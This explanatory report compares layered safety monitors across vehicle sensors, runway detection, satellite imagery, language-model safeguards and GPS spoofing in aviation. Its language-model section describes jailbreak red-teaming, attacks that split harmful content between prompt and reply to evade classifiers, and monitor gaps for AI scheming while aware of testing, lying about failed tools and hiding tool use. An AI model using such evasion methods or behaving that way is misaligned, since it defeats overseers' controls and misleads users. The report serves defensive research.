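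The 85.5 percent success rate may also just reflect the detector's ordinary performance. Khan and Hasan took the false objects from other KITTI scenes, so the inserted points had the shape of real cars and pedestrians, and a detector trained on KITTI should find many of them. Checking this would require knowing how often the detector finds genuine objects at the same distances.

The underlying concern is still justified, because a monitor that compares only the boxes will accept a false car that both sensors show in the same place. It remains unknown how often an attacker could make the sensors agree on a real road, and whether the false car would pass a check of its motion or shape, or a comparison with a third sensor.

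### A reference that the attacker cannot shape

A cross-modal check reliably exposes a spoof only if there is at least one reference that the attacker cannot alter to match the others. The power grid calculation led to the same condition. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) states this assumption explicitly for a monitor that compares radio messages from other vehicles with readings from a car's own sensors. An attacker who can falsify both the messages and the sensor readings can pass the check.

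*Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) found the same weakness with pedestrian sensors. When the false readings from several sensors were consistent with each other, every detector that looked only for statistical irregularities performed much worse. Every method tested had even more difficulty with an attack optimised using full knowledge of the deployed detector.

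The untouched reference sensor must also be sensitive to the specific kind of false data. In the middle two rows of the PercepGuard table, one sensor remained genuine, but detection was 97.9 percent when it was the speed sensor and 85.3 percent when it was the LiDAR. A thermometer would be independent of a false pedestrian but useless for detecting one. Radar is a better choice for detecting a phantom car because it measures distance and speed directly. An inertial sensor can help detect a false satellite position because it measures the vehicle's own motion.

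*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* suggests using sensors that attackers would have to reach in different ways, and hardware that checks whether anyone has altered a sensor's output. The hardware check would help against a forged message on the car's network, but not against a mirror beside the road, which misleads the sensor without altering its output.

Whether a reference is independent depends on the attacker. Man and colleagues note that tampering with a wheel-speed sensor from outside requires equipment within a few centimetres of the vehicle, so an attacker with a roadside projector is unlikely to control it. An attacker inside the car's network might forge the sensor's readings, unless the readings reach the monitor by a separate path.

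## Experiments that combine several monitors and measure what each adds

Engineers can have several monitors check each input separately and reject it if any of them raises an alarm, instead of comparing sensors with each other. The monitors may miss the same errors, so researchers have to run them on the same inputs and count how many additional errors each one catches.

### Three monitors on a runway detector

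Dario and colleagues combined several monitors for a network that finds the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft, and measured what each monitor added. They trained the network, a small object detector called YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. A detection counted as correct only if the predicted and true boxes had an intersection over union of at least 0.7.

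Each test image passed through three monitors in series:

1. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against a cone of normal approaches. For example, it required a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles and a roll of at most 10 degrees. In flight these values would come from satellite navigation and inertial sensors, but in the test they came from data stored with the image.
2. The OOD monitor measured the image's brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and number of edges. It rejected the image if any of the four was extreme by the standards of the training images.
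3. The activation monitor, which the paper calls an OMS monitor, stored boxes around the activations of correct detections and rejected detections that fell outside them.

The table gives the results as shares of all images.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Activation | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
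| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| ODD and activation | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 |
| OOD and activation | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

The full stack cut the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105, so it caught about half of the detector's errors. It also rejected correct results on 31 percent of all images. Dario and colleagues emphasise that the combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate monitors' gains, which they take as evidence that the three kinds of monitor complement each other. They acknowledge that the loss of availability is too large for a safety-critical system.

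The table's figures can be used to test whether the monitors fail independently, a calculation the paper does not make. Alone, the three monitors miss 77, 80 and 80 percent of the errors. If those misses were independent, 49 percent of the errors would get past all three, leaving a residual hazard of about 0.100. The measured value is 0.105, so the monitors failed almost independently.

However, independence alone does not make a monitor useful, because a monitor that rejects images at random also misses errors independently of every other monitor. The second calculation therefore compares the share of images rejected with the share of errors caught, which would be equal if rejection were random.

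| Monitors | Images rejected | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | 20% | 23% |
| OOD | 19% | 20% |
| Activation | 11% | 20% |
| All three | 41% | 48% |

The full stack did little better than random rejection. Only the activation monitor did clearly better, catching nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would.

The same figures also give the effect of adding each monitor to the other two. Adding the activation monitor rejected a further 5.9 percent of all images. The detector was wrong on 39 percent of those, compared with 20 percent of all the images that the ODD and OOD monitors had accepted, so the activation monitor picked out errors well. Adding the OOD monitor rejected a further 13.1 percent of images. The detector was wrong on 18 percent of those, the same share as among all the images that the other two had accepted, so on this test set the OOD monitor was no better than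 chance at picking out errors.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor, because some of the test images lay outside the approach cone. The specification requires the monitor to reject even correct detections there, but the metrics penalize it for doing so. On a normal approach, the aircraft would stay inside the cone and the ODD monitor would rarely raise an alarm.

### The same detector with damaged images

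The OOD monitor was more likely to be useful in another experiment, in which Dario and colleagues degraded the 2,212 images with changes in brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three strengths. The position data stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the damage, and they tested only the other two monitors. The table gives five of the 15 cases, with percentages calculated from the published figures.

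| Damage | Detector wrong | OOD monitor: errors caught | OOD monitor: images rejected | Activation monitor: errors caught | Activation monitor: images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong brightness | 61% | 100% | 100% | 34% | 30% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 13% |
| Strong fog | 29% | 96% | 95% | 27% | 17% |
| Mild fog | 24% | 37% | 40% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 19% | 16% | 17% |

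The OOD monitor contributed most here, but in seven of the 15 cases it rejected at least 98 percent of the images. Rejecting that many is sensible under strong noise, when the detector is usually wrong. In strong fog the detector was still right on 71 percent of the images, so most of the rejections were unnecessary for accuracy. They may still be correct under the specification, because the system's ODD covers only clear daylight. The ODD monitor had no weather data to check that condition, so the OOD monitor in effect enforced it.

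Under medium frosted blur, the two monitors together missed 71 percent of the detector's errors. The blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, but the OOD monitor rejected no more images than it did when the images were undamaged, apparently because this blur leaves brightness, saturation, entropy and edges within their usual ranges.

The activation monitor caught only 6 percent of the errors under strong noise. This is probably because it checks only the boxes the detector draws, and strong noise can hide the runway so completely that the detector draws none.

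### Ship segmentation with image, model and hardware signals

The runway monitors all used signals that took little computation to obtain, and none of those signals came from the computer's hardware. Bouhlal and Brust, in *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, included hardware signals in a study at the German Aerospace Center. Their network marks which pixels in satellite photographs belong to ships, and it ran on a small computer built for drones and other vehicles.

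In one experiment, researchers altered 10,000 photographs in ten ways. Two of the alterations, FGSM and PGD, were attacks calculated from the network's internals. The others were general distortions such as blur, noise and inverted colours. For each alteration, they trained separate classifiers on three groups of features to distinguish altered photographs from ordinary ones.

| Features | Examples | AUROC across the ten alterations |
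|---|---|---|
| Image | Texture, fine detail, average colour | 1.00 every time |
| Model profiling | Statistics of the network's output, running times | 0.52 to 0.89 |
| Hardware | Power draw, temperature, processor load | 0.48 to 0.51 |

Model profiling helped most with PGD and heavy black-and-white speckling, with an AUROC of 0.89 for each, compared with 0.71 for FGSM. In practice, it was mainly an output monitor, because the useful features were statistics of the network's output, such as the average probability that a pixel belongs to a ship, and running times added little.

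The hardware classifiers did no better than guessing. Their readings came every 10 milliseconds and covered the whole computer, including background programs. The researchers alternated between the kinds of photograph, one at a time, so that the chip's temperature would not reveal which kind was being processed. The result is consistent with the weak signal that Zoppi and Ceccarelli found with a similarly coarse tool.

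Bouhlal and Brust conclude that profiling offers complementary signals for some attacks, but they report scores only for each group of features separately. Those scores still show that combining the image and profiling classifiers could add little in the FGSM test. The image classifier missed 6 of 3,000 altered photographs and raised 14 false alarms on 3,000 ordinary ones, while the profiling classifier raised 724 false alarms. Rejecting a photograph when either classifier raised an alarm would therefore catch at most six more altered photographs and raise at least 710 more false alarms. A weighted sum of the scores could avoid most of those extra false alarms, but the image classifier made only 20 errors for it to correct.

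The perfect image scores would probably not carry over to unfamiliar attacks, because each classifier was trained and tested on the same alteration at the same strength. The image features also included file size, which might reveal how the researchers saved the altered photographs, although it was not among the features they found most informative. If a new attack fooled the image classifier, the profiling features might add more, but the study did not test this.

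### How monitors surround a language model

Some of the largest deployments of layered monitors protect language models. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The main threat here is misuse, such as a request for help with making a chemical weapon. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but attackers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to answer anyway. A universal jailbreak works on most forbidden questions in a subject.

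*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of monitor. A text monitor is another language model that reads the text going into or out of the protected model. It can be precise, but calling it often adds cost and delay. An activation monitor, or probe, is a small classifier that reads the protected model's activations while it writes. In the simplest case it computes a score for each token t:

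score_t = w · h_t + b

Here h_t is the list of activations at that token, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The protected model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe reading every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate text monitor with only 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

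These monitors also have an easier fallback than those in a car. If one raises an alarm, the system can stop the reply mid-sentence. That may annoy the user, but shutting off a car's driving system could leave people in a moving vehicle.

### Input and output classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Anthropic in which one text classifier monitors the input and another monitors the output. A language model generates training examples for both classifiers from a "constitution", a set of written rules that list permitted and forbidden content. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and the system stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold.

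The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody obtained answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give. One reported attack initially seemed to succeed, but the output classifier had flagged the reply and a software error had let up to 128 further tokens through.

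Sharma and colleagues then measured the contribution of each layer on a sample of the recorded attack prompts.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Safety training | 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The input classifier stopped six-sevenths of the attacks that got past safety training, and the output classifier stopped three-quarters of the rest. This is a much larger gain than the runway stack achieved. But the prototype refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

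An improved version, with rules about chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7 percent. Against a set of automatically generated attacks, the model blocked 14 percent with safety training alone and over 95 percent with the classifiers. The thousands of hours of human attacks were on an earlier version, which did not have this low refusal rate.

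### From two classifiers to a cascade

Later testing showed that an attacker could evade separate classifiers for the prompt and the reply by splitting the evidence of harm so that neither looked harmful alone. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt. Comparing a camera with a LiDAR can similarly reveal a problem when each looks normal by itself.

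The exchange classifier used 50 percent more compute than the pair it replaced. To reduce this, the researchers arranged monitors in a cascade, in which a monitor that needs little compute checks every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a monitor that needs more. In a simple cascade, the system refuses only if both monitors flag the conversation, whereas any monitor in the runway stack could reject an image on its own.

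Suppose a monitor that uses little compute escalates 98 percent of attacks and 5 percent of ordinary conversations to a second monitor that uses more. The second monitor flags 95 percent of the escalated attacks and 1 percent of the escalated ordinary conversations. The cascade catches 0.98 × 0.95, or 93 percent, of the attacks and wrongly stops 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05 percent, of the ordinary conversations. The second monitor runs on only about one conversation in 20. It cannot catch the 2 percent of attacks that the first monitor lets through, so engineers set the first monitor's threshold low. They can do this because a false alarm at that stage only uses some computing time.

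Anthropic's first cascade used a small text classifier followed by a larger one. Conversations reached the larger one about 10 percent of the time, and the small classifier accounted for 77 percent of the total cost because it had to read everything. The next version replaced the small classifier with a probe. For escalated conversations, the final score combines both monitors:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

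The table compares the four systems. A broad attack is one that obtained detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions. Costs are relative to the original pair, which is set at 100.

| System | Computing cost | Ordinary queries refused | Broad attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
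| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The cost reduction is large and well supported, but the cascade accounts for only part of it. Newer models and more efficient software alone cut the cost of running the large classifier by about two thirds. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe escalated about 5.5 percent of queries and the system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. Fewer than one in a hundred escalated queries would therefore have ended in a refusal.

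The improvement in security is less certain because the counts are small. At the original pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 broad attacks on average, and one or no such attacks would occur by chance about 12 percent of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and the rewards between rounds, which may have affected how hard people tried.

A test on about 7,000 recorded attack conversations gives better evidence for combining a probe with a text classifier. The pair let fewer attacks succeed than either monitor alone, and clearly fewer than a pair of text classifiers. The scores of the probe and the text classifier were also less correlated than those of the two text classifiers, although all three monitors were trained on similar examples. The researchers used the test data to choose the weights for each pair, which slightly inflates the results, but equal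 weights did almost as well.

### Google's probes and newer deployments

Google has deployed probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that how well a probe works on long prompts depends greatly on how it combines its token scores. A probe that averaged scores over the whole prompt missed 99 percent of attacks surrounded by long stretches of ordinary code. A probe that averaged over ten neighbouring tokens at a time and kept the highest result missed 3 percent.

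The researchers compared this probe with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that they had instructed to classify the same prompts.

| Test | Probe | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several messages missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless security questions rejected | 6.7% | 14.1% |

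The probe and the language model were each better on some kinds of prompt, which is a good reason to combine them. Google's cascade uses the probe's verdict when the probe's score is very low or very high, and the language model's verdict otherwise. With the language model handling about 8 percent of prompts, the cascade made fewer errors than either monitor alone and cost roughly a fiftieth as much as running the language model on every prompt. Error increased when the language model handled more prompts than at the best setting.

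The differences in total error are small and their uncertainty ranges mostly overlap, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy. The total weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a company with other priorities might prefer a different setting. Kramár and colleagues monitor only the prompt, and they acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

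OpenAI also uses a two-stage design. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns a sensitive subject such as biology, and if it does, a monitor that uses more compute examines it.

Anthropic's newer releases use another fallback. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that when Claude Fable 5 receives a flagged query about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the system can pass it to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this happens in under 5 percent of sessions. As in the Simplex architecture, another component takes over instead of the whole system stopping. More frequent alarms are tolerable when the user still gets an answer. The 5 percent figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05 percent above, because it counts sessions instead of queries and covers more subjects.

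Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) describes one model released in two forms. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The same model can thus have different layers for different users.

### Adding a detector of unfamiliar conversations

Classifiers trained on known kinds of misuse may miss new kinds of failure. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests whether out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors can catch the failures these classifiers miss. Commercial monitors were trained on many known failures, so the researchers trained their own monitors on a restricted set of conversations. Their benchmark, MOOD, tests these monitors on seven kinds of failure that the training set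 excludes.

The basic monitor is a guard model, a language model trained to label conversations as safe or unsafe. The researchers added two OOD detectors. One measures perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the text hard to predict. The other measures the Mahalanobis distance between the guard's activations for a new conversation and those for safe training conversations. The combined score is

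S = S_guard + λ × S_OOD

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, so they needed no examples of the new failures. The table gives the share of unsafe conversations detected when each monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of familiar safe ones.

| Failure | One guard | Five guards | Guard and both OOD detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 48.4% | 70.0% |
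| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming while aware of being tested | 37.1% | 28.8% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 48.2% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 80.4% | 89.7% |

The paper reports that average recall rose from 39 to 45 percent. The exact averages in its results are 38.8 and 45.7 percent, but they include an eighth set of unsafe conversations that resemble the training data. Averaging only the seven unfamiliar failures gives 31.3 and 39.2 percent, a slightly larger gain from a lower starting point.

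Almost all of the gain came from jailbreaks, scheming, flattery and control. The combination still missed nearly every case of insecure code or deception about tools. Feng and colleagues explain that a lie about a failed tool may involve only a few unusual words, which hardly affect an average over the whole conversation. The same dilution caused Google's simplest probe to fail on long prompts.

Adding four more guards did not help, because all five gave highly correlated scores. A small guard combined with out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors matched or beat a guard 20 times its size that had no such detectors. The detectors helped because they measure whether a conversation is familiar rather than whether it looks harmful.

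The Mahalanobis detector can also raise false alarms on unfamiliar kinds of harmless conversation, which the 1 percent false alarm rate does not include. The guard alone flagged none of the harmless conversations translated into Swahili, but the guard with the detector flagged 98.4 percent. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data reduced this to 7.6 percent without lowering recall. Developers can therefore fix such false alarms quickly, but only after they notice each new kind of harmless conversation.

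### Layers that miss the same requests

Safety training is itself a layer, so a monitor adds most when it catches requests that the model would otherwise answer. Karne (2026) measured this in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* with 647 harmful requests, each worded indirectly, directly and bluntly. The model answered 340 of the indirect versions at least once in eight tries, but only 12 of the blunt ones.

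The monitors also did worst on indirect wording. Llama Guard 3, one of the monitors, flagged 26 percent of the indirect requests that the model refused and 4 percent of those it answered. Karne found that the model and the monitors both rely on explicit wording to detect harm, so indirect wording weakens several layers at once. Probes on the model's activations had the same weakness.

Of the 21 pairs among seven monitors, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would if their misses were independent. Karne then tested the monitors on 344 requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly. With a total false positive rate of 1 percent, the best single monitor let 153 through. All seven together let 184 through, because each needed a stricter threshold to stay within the shared limit. Correcting the shared weakness was far more effective than adding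 monitors that also had it. Retraining one guard on requests in all three wordings, together with harmless examples, raised its recall on requests that the model answered from 24 to 89 percent.

A stack of monitors works better when the monitors are built differently. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) studied monitors for AI agents, which are language models that run commands or edit files. A layer of 174 fixed rules searched each proposed action for dangerous patterns, and several language models judged the same action. The test set included 560 actions that the monitors should block.

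| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules were less accurate than either language model but worked better as an added layer, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to choosing one. Yang also added a package for cloud services to the rules. The package reduced the rules' miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that a stack of three language models had missed.

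How much a layer appears to add also depends on what happens after an alarm. One language model answered "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, asking for a human decision. This counts as a catch only if a person is available to decide, and changing whether such answers counted as catches reversed five of Yang's conclusions. The near independence of rules and language models describes only these recorded actions. On an unfamiliar collection the rules missed 52.9 percent of dangerous actions, and an attacker who knew the rules could write actions that match none of them.

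Attackers have also defeated layered safeguards. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found that a seven-layer stack failed more often under attack than separate tests of its layers predicted.

### Where an extra layer helps

In the vision experiments, the runway monitors used different evidence and missed errors almost independently, but two of them were hardly better than chance at finding the detector's errors. Many of the language monitors were strong individually, but their detections overlapped because they relied on similar cues. An extra layer helps only if it finds errors better than chance among the inputs that the existing layers accept. The runway activation monitor did this, as did the fixed rules for AI agents and the combination of a probe with a text classifier.

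In both fields, OOD detectors caught failures that the other monitors had missed, but they also rejected too many inputs, including 95 percent of the images in strong fog and 98 percent of the harmless Swahili conversations. They are most useful where unfamiliar inputs are rare and the fallback has little downside, or where specifications require the system to stop outside known conditions.

Cascades carry over less easily from language to vision. A company that serves millions of users can share one expensive classifier among them, so its cost depends on the average share of conversations that are escalated. A vehicle has to carry enough computing power for the worst case, in which every frame is escalated. Otherwise, an attacker can cause the missed deadlines described earlier by triggering constant escalation.

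A successful jailbreak has to produce a harmful reply, so the conversation contains evidence of the attack, however well disguised, but a perfectly spoofed image may contain none. If an attacker replayed images of a normal landing while the aircraft was off course but still inside the approach cone, all three runway monitors could accept them. The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's position but doesn't compare it with the image.

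The runway experiment did not test a check that compares the detector's box with where the runway should appear. Software could have calculated that location from the aircraft's position and angles and a map of the airport, all of which were already available. Such a check might add more protection against replay than another monitor on the image or the activations, provided the attacker had not also falsified the aircraft's position.

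## Field evidence from satellite navigation and identity verification

Aircraft usually get their position from satellite navigation, and attackers now falsify that position on many flights a day. Most satellite navigation receivers use no machine learning, but the monitoring problem has the same structure as in machine learning systems. A receiver gets plausible data, must check whether they match the real world, and passes the result to other systems. Companies that verify people's identity by video have the same problem with images of faces, and they use neural networks for much of the verification.

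### How a receiver checks its satellites

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its position and the time. The receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and converts this into a distance:

r_i = ‖p − s_i‖ + b

Here r_i is the measured distance to satellite i, s_i is the satellite's position, p is the receiver's position, and b is the error from the receiver's own clock, expressed as a distance. The three coordinates of p and the clock error b make four unknowns. Four satellites provide just enough measurements to calculate them, with none left to check the result.

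Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) uses extra satellites for this check. Suppose the receiver is using five, and a fault makes one appear 300 metres too far away. Usually no position fits all five distances, so the receiver raises an alarm. It cannot identify the faulty satellite, because any four of the five fit some position perfectly. With six satellites, it can leave out each one in turn and test the other five. Only the set without the faulty satellite fits.

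An attacker who forges every signal can choose a false position and calculate the distance from there to each satellite. The forged distances agree perfectly, so they pass the test, just as consistent false meter readings do in a power grid. The real signals are very weak by the time they reach the aircraft, so a stronger forgery drowns them out.

The forged signals usually all come from one transmitter on the ground, but RAIM does not detect this either. The path from the transmitter to the aircraft adds the same distance to every r_i, and the receiver treats this shared addition as an error in its own clock. Every receiver that locks on to the forged signals therefore calculates the same false position, wherever it is. An antenna that measures the direction of each signal could detect that they all come from the same place.

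RAIM can still catch an attack that spoofs only some of the satellite signals. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* quotes the flight software company APG as saying that RAIM helps against some attempts but not against forgeries that reproduce the real arrangement of satellites.

### Clocks and radio beacons

A separate clock can reveal the delay that RAIM does not detect. If a transmitter 60 kilometres away sends forged signals stamped with the exact time, they arrive 200 microseconds late. When the receiver locks on to them, its time appears to jump by about that amount. If the aircraft has its own clock that drifts by less than 1 microsecond a second, a monitor can reject the jump. The attacker could send the signals 200 microseconds early, but this would correct the time only for aircraft at that distance.

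Many real forgeries are much cruder. Aviation Week quotes a 2024 report from a working group convened by OPSGROUP, an organisation of pilots, dispatchers and controllers. According to the report, the false data typically include the wrong date and time as well as the wrong coordinates. But a clock that takes its time from the satellites will accept the false time too.

Radio beacons on the ground give an aircraft its distance or direction from a known point. If the false position is 3.5 nautical miles (6.5 km) to one side of the true one and the beacon is 40 nautical miles (74 km) ahead, the expected distance to the beacon changes by only 0.15 nautical miles, which measurement error might hide. The expected direction changes by 5 degrees, which is easier to detect. The distance to a second beacon off to the side would also expose the error.

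This defence needs working beacons. The working group observed that the industry had been moving away from them and called for a reversal. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, has also urged governments to keep the beacons as a backup.

### How slowly a false position has to move

An inertial system uses its sensors' readings to calculate how far the aircraft has moved from a known starting point. It uses no radio signals, so a transmitter cannot directly make it report a false position, but its small measurement errors accumulate.

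Suppose these errors grow by at most 1 nautical mile an hour. Over any ten minutes, the satellite and inertial systems should then agree on the aircraft's movement to within a sixth of a nautical mile, and a monitor can raise an alarm if they don't. To stay within this limit, the false position can drift away from the true one at no more than about half a metre per second, slower than a walking pace. An attacker would need an hour to create an error of 1 nautical mile. At 450 knots, the aircraft would cover 450 nautical miles in that time and might well leave the transmitter's range. (Real inertial errors also swing back and forth, so a practical limit has to be looser.)

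The protection is weaker if the inertial system uses satellite positions to correct itself, as it does in the hybrid mode on some aircraft. In the worst case, it treats the first ten minutes of false drift as an error in its own speed and corrects that speed to match. The inertial position then also drifts at 1 nautical mile an hour, so the attacker can move the false position at 2 nautical miles an hour without exceeding the limit, then at 3, and so on. The table gives the largest error the attacker can create without an alarm.

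| Time | Separate inertial system | Hybrid system, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.17 nautical miles | 0.17 nautical miles |
| 30 minutes | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 hour | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| 2 hours | 2.0 | 13.0 |

A well-designed hybrid system limits its corrections to errors its sensors could plausibly have, so it should do better than the right-hand column. Even so, the best time to separate the two systems is before the aircraft reaches an area with spoofing. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup (2024) advises crews to turn off the hybrid mode where applicable, stop the flight management computer from using GPS, and set the aircraft's clock to run by itself if possible. It warns that cutting GPS from the flight management computer does not protect the terrain warning system or the weather radar, which also use GPS.

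Slow drift requires an attacker who targets a particular aircraft. Most spoofing that reaches airliners is a side effect of attempts to misdirect drones and military aircraft in war zones, and nobody has tuned it to an airliner's inertial system. A Honeywell manager told Aviation Week that the industry should prepare for targeted attacks. Preparing is sensible, but his recommendation isn't evidence that such attacks are happening.

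### An approach to Bacău

On the night of December 1–2, 2025, a Dan Air Airbus A319 was flying from London Luton to Bacău, Romania. Deșteptarea's *Serious Incident Involving Dan Air Airbus A319 During Approach to Bacău* gives the sequence of events from the airline's internal investigation.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:32 | GPS performance starts to degrade over central Romania |
| 23:45 | Controllers tell the crew that radar places the aircraft about 3.5 nautical miles from the position on its instruments |
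| 23:55 | The terrain warning system raises an alarm and the crew abandon the approach |
| 00:20 | The aircraft lands safely after a second approach with guidance from controllers |

The aircraft's navigation system appears to have accepted the false position. *Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air*, a notice from the French investigation bureau BEA, reports that messages about faults in both GPS receivers appeared several times. Yet the system indicated "HIGH ACCURACY" when the aircraft was about 4 nautical miles to the right of the localizer, a radio beam that marks the line of the runway. This indication reflects the system's own estimate of its error, which can be small even when the position is wrong.

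The controllers' radar and the localizer, neither of which depended on GPS, contradicted the instruments. The terrain warning is harder to interpret because the warning system takes its position from GPS. Spoofing can make it raise false alarms or miss real terrain. The GPS Spoofing Workgroup ranked this as its greatest safety concern, partly because the system may not work properly even after GPS returns. But BEA's notice lists proximity to the ground as part of the incident, so the alarm may have been correct.

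The radar comparison exposed the error ten minutes before the terrain warning. The crew did not recognise the problem then because the instruments still looked normal. The airline also mentions fatigue, a heavy workload, great trust in GPS and confirmation bias. A cross-check can therefore work and still not prevent a dangerous situation if no fallback follows. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) recommends that crews compare their position with air traffic control before they start troubleshooting. (GNSS is the general term for satellite navigation, of which GPS is the American system.)

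If the displacement began when GPS performance degraded, the position moved 3.5 nautical miles in 13 minutes, or about 16 nautical miles an hour. That is many times the drift in the example above, so a comparison with a separate inertial system should have revealed it. Dan Air found no permanent technical fault and blamed spoofing, but that explanation is not official, and an airline has an interest in blaming an external cause. The Romanian authorities opened their own investigation.

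A false position can spread in the same way without an attacker. In May 2022, the bulk carrier Rosco Poplar came within 200 metres of a reef in the Great Barrier Reef. One of its three GPS units had started giving wrong positions, probably because of a faulty antenna, according to gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction*. The electronic chart, the radars and the ship's position broadcasts all used the wrong position, and the displays did not use the other two units to correct it.

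The traffic service on shore did receive an unusual grounding alert. As ATSB's *Pilotage competency assurance safety recommendation after near grounding in Great Barrier Reef* explains, the operator judged it to be an error, so the crew got no timely warning. (ATSB is Australia's transport safety investigator.)

### What the counts include

An IATA programme collects flight data from more than 300 operators. In these data, GPS losses per 1,000 flights rose from 28.1 in 2021 to 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. The figures come from aircraft recordings, so they do not depend on pilots filing reports. But they count only lost signals and can miss spoofing, because a receiver that accepts forged signals may never lose its position. IATA is still developing a measure of spoofing for the programme.

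Reported spoofing incidents rose 193 percent from 2023 to 2025, according to Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026). Reported jamming, in which an attacker drowns out the signals without replacing them, rose 67 percent, and the rate of recorded GPS losses rose 43 percent. More flights and better reporting could account for part of the difference, so the 193 percent figure may not accurately reflect how much spoofing itself has grown.

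Reported totals differ enormously between sources. FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference* cites a US Federal Aviation Administration figure of 900 spoofing reports a day worldwide in June 2025. GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference* gives India's total as 1,951 cases in the two years to November 2025, fewer than three a day, even though India requires airlines to report all interference. India has only part of the world's air traffic, but crews also cannot report interference they do not notice.

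Honeywell told Aviation Week that the European regulator EASA had reported 6,000 spoofing events in 2024 and that the true number was thought to be 50 times higher. The article gives no basis for the factor of 50, and Honeywell sells navigation equipment, so it profits from concern about spoofing. Substantial underreporting is still likely, since OPSGROUP's *GPS Spoofing* (2024) counted 41,000 affected flights worldwide in one month that summer, almost seven times EASA's figure for the whole year.

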